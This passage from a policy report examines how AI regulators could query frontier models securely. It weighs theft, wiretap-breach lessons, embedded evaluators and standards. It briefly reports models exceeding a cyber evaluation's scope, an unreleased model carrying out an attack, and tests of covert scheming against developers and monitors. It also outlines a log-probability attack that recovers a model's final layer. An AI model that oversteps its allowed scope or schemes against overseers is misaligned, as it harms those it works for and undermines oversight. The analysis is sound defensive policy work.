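| System prompts and settings | None | Manipulation |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Jailbreaks |
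| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and scaffolds | Access persistence | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Capability reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and a high rating doesn't mean an attack is likely. They also left out access by regulators and police. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* likewise treats government access separately from access by independent evaluators and companies defending their own systems.

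Most of the risks also apply to a regulator, because a thief can use a regulator's stolen login as easily as anyone else's. Accidental exposure may be a bigger problem for a regulator, because it has to show evidence to courts and accused companies. Manipulation is a smaller problem if the regulator's fine-tuning jobs only add weights that the server later deletes.

The matrix by Hurel and colleagues ranks prompts and replies among the least risky kinds of access overall, but it has no row for a model without safeguards. Someone who steals a login to such a "helpful-only" model can immediately ask it for help with a weapon, so a regulator should treat prompting it as high-risk access.

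The recommended technical controls, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and accounts limited to what the test requires, suit a regulator well. Some of the other controls would undermine an investigation. The report recommends that the developer approve access on a need-to-know basis and review patterns in the queries, which would let the company refuse tests and see what the regulator was looking for. It also suggests contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, but a regulator may need its transcripts as evidence for years. Telling the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours makes sense even during an investigation, as long as the regulator saves its evidence first.

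### What replies and log-probabilities give away

The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is called the hidden dimension, and companies often keep it secret because it helps outsiders estimate the model's size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the hidden dimension from log-probabilities in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

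If a model had only two internal numbers, its list of scores for any prompt would be a mixture of the lists for two other prompts. With 2,048 internal numbers, each new list is a mixture of earlier ones after about 2,048 prompts. An attacker can therefore find the number of internal numbers, called the hidden dimension, by counting how many prompts it takes to reach that point.

OpenAI's API returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, so researchers could collect the log-probabilities of all tokens a few at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered essentially the whole last layer of two small models for less than $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

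OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped customers from getting log-probabilities for text they supplied. The interface would have to restore that function for evaluators looking for rare answers.

Limiting what the server returns would remove most of the danger. The attack needs more scores than the square of the model's hidden dimension, so a model with a hidden dimension of 10,000 would require more than 100 million. If the server returned one total score per text, an evaluator who submitted 100,000 texts would get only about a thousandth of that. But if it returned a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, one transcript of slightly more than 10,000 tokens would be enough. When a test needs scores for the whole vocabulary, the server should do the calculation and return only the result.

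Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from stealing one layer of a model and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Their finding is a good reason to limit regulators' access to log-probabilities, but not to refuse it altogether.

Copying a model's abilities through its replies is a more serious threat. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its models on replies collected from OpenAI's models through automated queries. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not a break-in. An intruder on a regulator's connection would get better training material than a customer does, including the full reasoning that providers usually hide. Limits on log-probabilities wouldn't help, because the text itself is valuable. The regulator therefore has to guard its stored transcripts as carefully as its logins.

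Giving the regulator its own copy of the weights would be riskier still. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Running the regulator's programs on the provider's servers avoids this risk.

### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

American telephone companies have had to build standard access for the police since 1994, when Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Their networks must let officers with legal authority, such as a court order, intercept a customer's calls and see whom the customer contacted. The FCC (2025), which regulates American telecoms, explains that the police can't dictate how a company designs its equipment. A company complies if it follows a published industry standard, and one of its own employees must activate each wiretap.

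*China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, by Schneier, recalls that security experts argued against such backdoors for years. In autumn 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group may have spent months inside systems that handle wiretap requests, according to the Journal's reporting, cited in Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered police requests. The agencies also confirmed the theft of customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

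EPIC (2025), a privacy group, says the Salt Typhoon hack succeeded by exploiting the access that CALEA required. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) is less specific, saying that Salt Typhoon infiltrated at least eight American companies through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Salt Typhoon may therefore have got in by ordinary means and found the wiretap information once inside. A foreign intelligence service can use such information to learn which of its agents the police are watching. The AI equivalent would be a regulator's secret test questions and its list of unfixed failures.

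In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged companies to secure their networks, and said companies were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords. In November, after a change of administration, it withdrew the ruling, saying that the relevant duty covered only interception within a company's "switching premises" and that companies were already improving their security voluntarily. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the decision "a hope and a dream". A law that requires an AI interface should avoid this dispute by also imposing security duties that cover every system from which an intruder could reach the interface.

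### Shared standards and shared weaknesses

Companies that follow a common standard often use the same software, so one flaw can expose them all. The Salt Typhoon attacks don't show that a common standard is dangerous in itself, since known weaknesses in each company's network seem to have been enough to let the attackers in.

Suppose five AI providers each build their own interface, and each interface has a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year (all figures in this example are invented). The chance of at least one breach is 41 per cent, but the chance that all five are breached in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If the providers instead share one well-tested program with a 4 per cent chance of a breach, the average number of exposed models falls from 0.5 to 0.2 a year, but the chance that all five are exposed rises to 1 in 25.

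The providers could get much of the benefit of sharing with less of this danger if they used the same message format and faced the same security tests, but each ran its own server and held its own keys. A team that found a weakness in one server could quickly check the other four for the same flaw. The regulator should also connect to each provider directly, because a central gateway would give an attacker a single route to every model.

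### What each safeguard costs the evaluation

Some safeguards barely affect a test, while others rule out whole methods.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Room on the provider's premises | Remote attacks and copying | Travel, limited hours and less privacy from the company |
| Isolated enclave | Either side seeing the other's secrets | Both sides must approve the code in advance, which makes it hard to improvise |
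| Logins that expire within hours | Long use of a stolen login | Almost none, if tests already running can finish |
| Limit on output size | Bulk copying of weights | Very little work with raw activations |
| Two-person approval | One careless or dishonest person | Delays, and staff on call |

Expiring logins should be standard, but they wouldn't have stopped the Mythos group, because its member at the contractor could presumably have logged in again. Requiring a second person's approval or restricting the account to one approved test might have stopped the group.

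For models without safeguards, one approver should work for the regulator and the other for the provider, much as a telephone company's employee activates each wiretap. An intruder who controlled the regulator's systems then couldn't approve his own request. The provider's approver should see which version will run and for how long, but not the questions, and should have to answer within an hour or so. If the approvers had to renew an eight-hour login each time it expired, a five-day test would need 15 approvals, some at night. It would be easier to approve the whole test once and ask again only if someone changed the program or the model.

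A limit on output size works well against the theft of weights. The transcripts of a 30,000-run test take up about 24 gigabytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would not slow a five-day test. At that rate, a thief would need 200 days to copy a 2-terabyte model, or 50 days after compressing it from 16 bits per weight to 4. But the evaluator could download raw activations for only about 5,000 tokens a day. An evaluator who needed more could work in a room at the company, but would have shorter hours and might be watched.

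Enclave technology is still developing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority.

### The regulator as a target

Intruders have also broken into the government's side of the wiretap system. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. The network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* says the intruders came in through an internet provider that supplied the FBI, and that nobody has confirmed they intercepted the content of calls.

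The FBI has far more money and experience in keeping secrets than any AI regulator. Small organisations such as the American testing centre or the EU AI Office's safety unit would struggle to manage keys, watch for intruders and approve sensitive tests at all hours. They could hire contractors, but that would create more accounts like the one that gave access to Mythos.

A regulator also concentrates risk more than any single provider does, because it may hold credentials for every company's models. It should keep each provider's credentials on a separate machine and store its secret test questions apart from its findings. The security assessment that Hurel and colleagues recommend for private evaluators should apply to the regulator too. The national cybersecurity agency could carry it out instead of a provider, which might fail the regulator to avoid being tested. Until it passes, the regulator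 could still test public models through ordinary accounts and do more sensitive work on the providers' premises.

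## Who should run the interface, and what could replace it

The regulator's own staff could run the queries, as could outside experts it appoints, private verifiers licensed by the government, or a body that the AI companies run together. A regulator that would struggle to keep its passwords secure could leave the queries to one of the other groups. Evaluators could also work inside the companies without an interface.

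| Who sends the queries | Independence | Skill | Speed | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Good from companies, uncertain from politicians | Hard to recruit | Can start within hours | Can use classified information | Taxes or a levy |
| Appointed experts | Weaker if they also work for providers | Can suit each test | Each appointment takes time | More people hold the secrets | A fee for each test |
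| Licensed verifiers | Weak if the provider chooses and pays them | Can offer high salaries | Already on hand | Classified information is hard to get | The provider pays |
| An industry body | Depends on who can overrule it | Companies can lend engineers | Quick if members agree | Rivals may fear for their secrets | Members' fees |

### Officials, experts and licensed verifiers

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), written for the American think tank Third Way, compares government testing with private verification. A government agency has clear authority and can consult the intelligence services more easily than a private firm can. But Sexton worries that it would be slow. AI companies release new models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration took until June 2026 to approve a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. The FDA comparison fits an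 agency that must approve a product before anyone can sell it, but a regulator that only queries models doesn't hold up a launch.

The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers, which might improve safety without slowing the American AI industry and might shield decisions from White House pressure. But developers would pay their own verifiers, and the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model, so political pressure could affect that final decision.

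Accounting has already had trouble with companies paying their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, which had largely policed themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

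Under EU law the Commission chooses outside experts itself, which avoids this problem, but it has few candidates to choose from. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract with an AI provider, it would lose several of the best-known evaluators. Some evaluators also have political opponents. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that they have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Mixed teams would help with both problems, but the regulator still needs its own skilled staff to choose the experts and judge their results.

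### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. He wanted testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

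FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mostly by its members' fees and by fines. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. An AI version could borrow the companies' best engineers, update its tests within weeks and fund itself without waiting for Congress, which would give it a serious advantage over the underfunded American testing centre.

But FINRA's power comes from the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join, and the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body that companies could leave would have no more power over them than today's voluntary agreements do. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. A frontier AI body might have six members, and losing one could cost it a sixth of its income. Industry bodies can also be slow. FINRA and the stock exchanges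 took 12 years to build the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Companies could instead test each other's models. Elon Musk called for this in September, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes an earlier attempt. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. A regulator could treat their findings as tips and check them through its own connection.

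### The dispute over embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum answered with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

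- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- access to the board
- freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities and perspectives at each company.

The companies seemed to agree about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators made them public.

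On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

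Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

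OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its practice a few months earlier. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of its report. OpenAI may have changed its policy since then, but the test still shows that technical access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent.

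Even a small redaction can remove useful evidence. METR's October 2025 review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version (METR, 2025). The differences helped show how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers had less evidence to judge OpenAI's response.

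### What OpenAI's evaluators may do

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, one of the four, describes its agreement in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read selected safety tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

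Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions. The agreement also prohibits publishing results about internal-only models, so Transluce could not have published results about the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

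Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

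Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

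### What insiders can see and an interface can't

Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. An interface could help assess some of these claims more than others.

| Claim | Where the best evidence is |
|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage such behaviour | Training records and the staff who ran the training |
| Strong tests don't provoke it | Replies and agent runs, which an interface can supply |
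| Models haven't attempted it during internal use | Logs of the company's own use |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Reasoning traces from an interface, plus the monitors' records |

Embedded staff can also learn things they didn't know to ask about. An engineer might mention that the company skipped a test to meet a launch date, and no query to the model would reveal that. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

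An interface also lets the regulator send the same secret test to every provider, repeat it after each update, and compare the results with the public product. Embedded teams mostly work at one company, on its computers, for a limited time, and they may come to like the people whose work they are judging. The two methods can correct each other. For example, a member of an embedded team who hears that a new model behaves oddly during long tasks can tell the regulator, which can then run 30,000 such tasks without revealing to the company which results it is looking for.

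### Objections to direct querying

Regulators lack skilled staff. The American centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. But Britain's better-funded institute shows a government can build a capable team. Sexton wants Congress to give the American centre at least $100 million a year. If each employee cost $400,000 including overheads, half of that would pay for 125 people. A common interface would also let staff spend less time adapting tests to each company's system.

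Skilled testers can still lose control of a test. On 3 August the British institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI has since announced plans for stop conditions and clearer incident-reporting processes. An interface should therefore accept a request that halts every run at once, and the standard should specify whom the evaluator must tell about an incident and how soon.

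Another objection is that customers will mistake a passed test for government approval. American securities law deals with this risk by requiring a prospectus to state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the investment. An AI regulator could publish a limited finding, such as "no failures in 30,000 runs of this configuration", with the date and the types of prompt used. The law should also say that a good result doesn't excuse a company from liability.

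Bad results also need to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants a clear division of responsibilities and rules that make companies fix deficiencies.

Models also change soon after a test. This weakens every kind of evaluation, but a regulator with a permanent connection can retest more easily than one limited to a six-week visit. At the prices used earlier for agent runs, a 3,000-run test costs about $12,000. Running one every week would cost $624,000 a year per model, and each test with no failures would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. The regulator could save the 30,000-run test for major updates.

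### Political pressure and spying

A government might use its access to punish a company it dislikes. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way past the model's safeguards and told officials who hadn't been involved in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and asks whether the administration was already inclined to punish Anthropic after falling out with it over defence work.

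Officials could suspend Fable 5 without an evaluation interface, so refusing to build one wouldn't remove that power. But an interface could give a hostile administration more excuses to use it, because determined testers can usually find a way past a model's safeguards. The best protection is to give every provider the same core tests and publish, before testing begins, the failure rates that would trigger action. If the fictional providers North and South both failed in 2 per cent of runs, a government would struggle to defend an order against North alone in court.

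Political pressure can also protect companies. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported critics' fears that the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, but a more prominent centre isn't much use to the public if it can't publish bad news. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

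A regulator would be safer from government interference if its head served a fixed term, its income came from a levy, and the law required it to publish its findings after removing dangerous details. These protections would not stop a determined government, but they would make interference easier to see.

Intelligence agencies might want the access too, since a model without safeguards that finds software flaws is as useful to a spy as to a tester. No public evidence shows that American testers have misused their access in this way, but the worry is plausible because the president's new "AI czar", Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The law could bar intelligence agencies from using the regulator's credentials and require testers to report any real software flaw to its maker. The provider could also compare the amount of text each test uses with the approved plan.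 If a test expected to need 6 billion tokens used 20 billion, an independent official could open the log to find out why.

### Who writes the standard

Formal standards bodies consult widely but can be slow. The European bodies writing standards for the AI Act missed their original deadline of April 2025. Companies could move faster. After the British incident, OpenAI said it would convene national institutes, evaluators and other AI companies to improve high-risk testing. The companies' engineers have essential knowledge, but whoever convenes the group has a lot of influence over its agenda.

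British open banking offers a middle course. The competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to fund a separate organisation to write a common API standard. For AI, engineers from the providers, evaluators and regulator could draft the standard, and the regulator could approve it, as the SEC approves FINRA's rules. Providers should be able to show that a request is impractical or unsafe, but they shouldn't vote on which requests are compulsory.

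The drafters could publish a new version of the standard every year and support the old one for another 12 months. If a request made no sense for a new kind of model, they could issue a temporary extension and decide later whether to keep it. A fixed timetable would let companies plan the work and prevent a provider from delaying a change by asking for more consultation.

### Testing the interface itself

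A written standard isn't enough, because two companies can read the same sentence differently. A conformance test is a set of requests with known correct results that shows whether a server follows the standard. For an evaluation interface, it could include these checks:

1. Send a harmless phrase that every filter must block, first with filters on and then with them off. The server should block it only the first time.
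2. Ask for a setting the server doesn't support. It should reply "not supported" and not run the request without it.
3. Request the probabilities of every possible next token. They should add up to one.
4. Break the connection during an agent run. The log should record an error, not a pass.
5. Send the full guaranteed volume of text for an hour and measure the delays.

Antivirus companies already use something like the harmless phrase in the first check. They agreed on a short, safe file that their products detect as if it were a virus, so customers can check that the protection works. An AI provider could cheat by making its filters treat the agreed phrase specially, so the regulator should also try some secret prompts. Passing these checks would show that the server follows the format, but not that it is running the right weights.

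The first trial could use one willing provider and an older public model. An embedded team with deep access could study the same model, and if it found a serious problem that the interface missed, the drafters would know which request to add. To test the regulator's staff as well as the software, the provider could also secretly serve a different model on a few dates and see whether the regulator noticed.

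A standard built around one provider will tend to suit that provider. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, requires at least two independent, compatible implementations before it gives a specification its highest status. AI regulators could likewise make the interface compulsory only after a second provider, with differently built software, has implemented it. They should also expect delays. When British open banking began in January 2018, more than half of the nine banks required to take part needed extra time.

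### Using another country's results

If six countries each ran the same 30,000-run test, they would spend a total of about $720,000 on computing instead of $120,000, and each would have dangerous transcripts to protect. Chemical regulators have avoided much similar duplication since 1981 through an agreement of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Member countries accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed common test methods and quality rules, but each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

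AI regulators could share data on the same terms. A provider's signature on each record would let a second country check for tampering without having to trust the first. The second country would also have to compare the fingerprint with that of the version sold in its own market, because a company may use different filters or system prompts there.

Politics could limit the sharing, because the American centre has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Voluntary testing agreements may also prevent it or the British institute from passing results on. Countries that want to share results should write the right to do so into the law or agreement that gives them access. A small country with no frontier developer would gain the most from sharing, because it could check another regulator's records and spend its own money on a few hundred queries in its own language.
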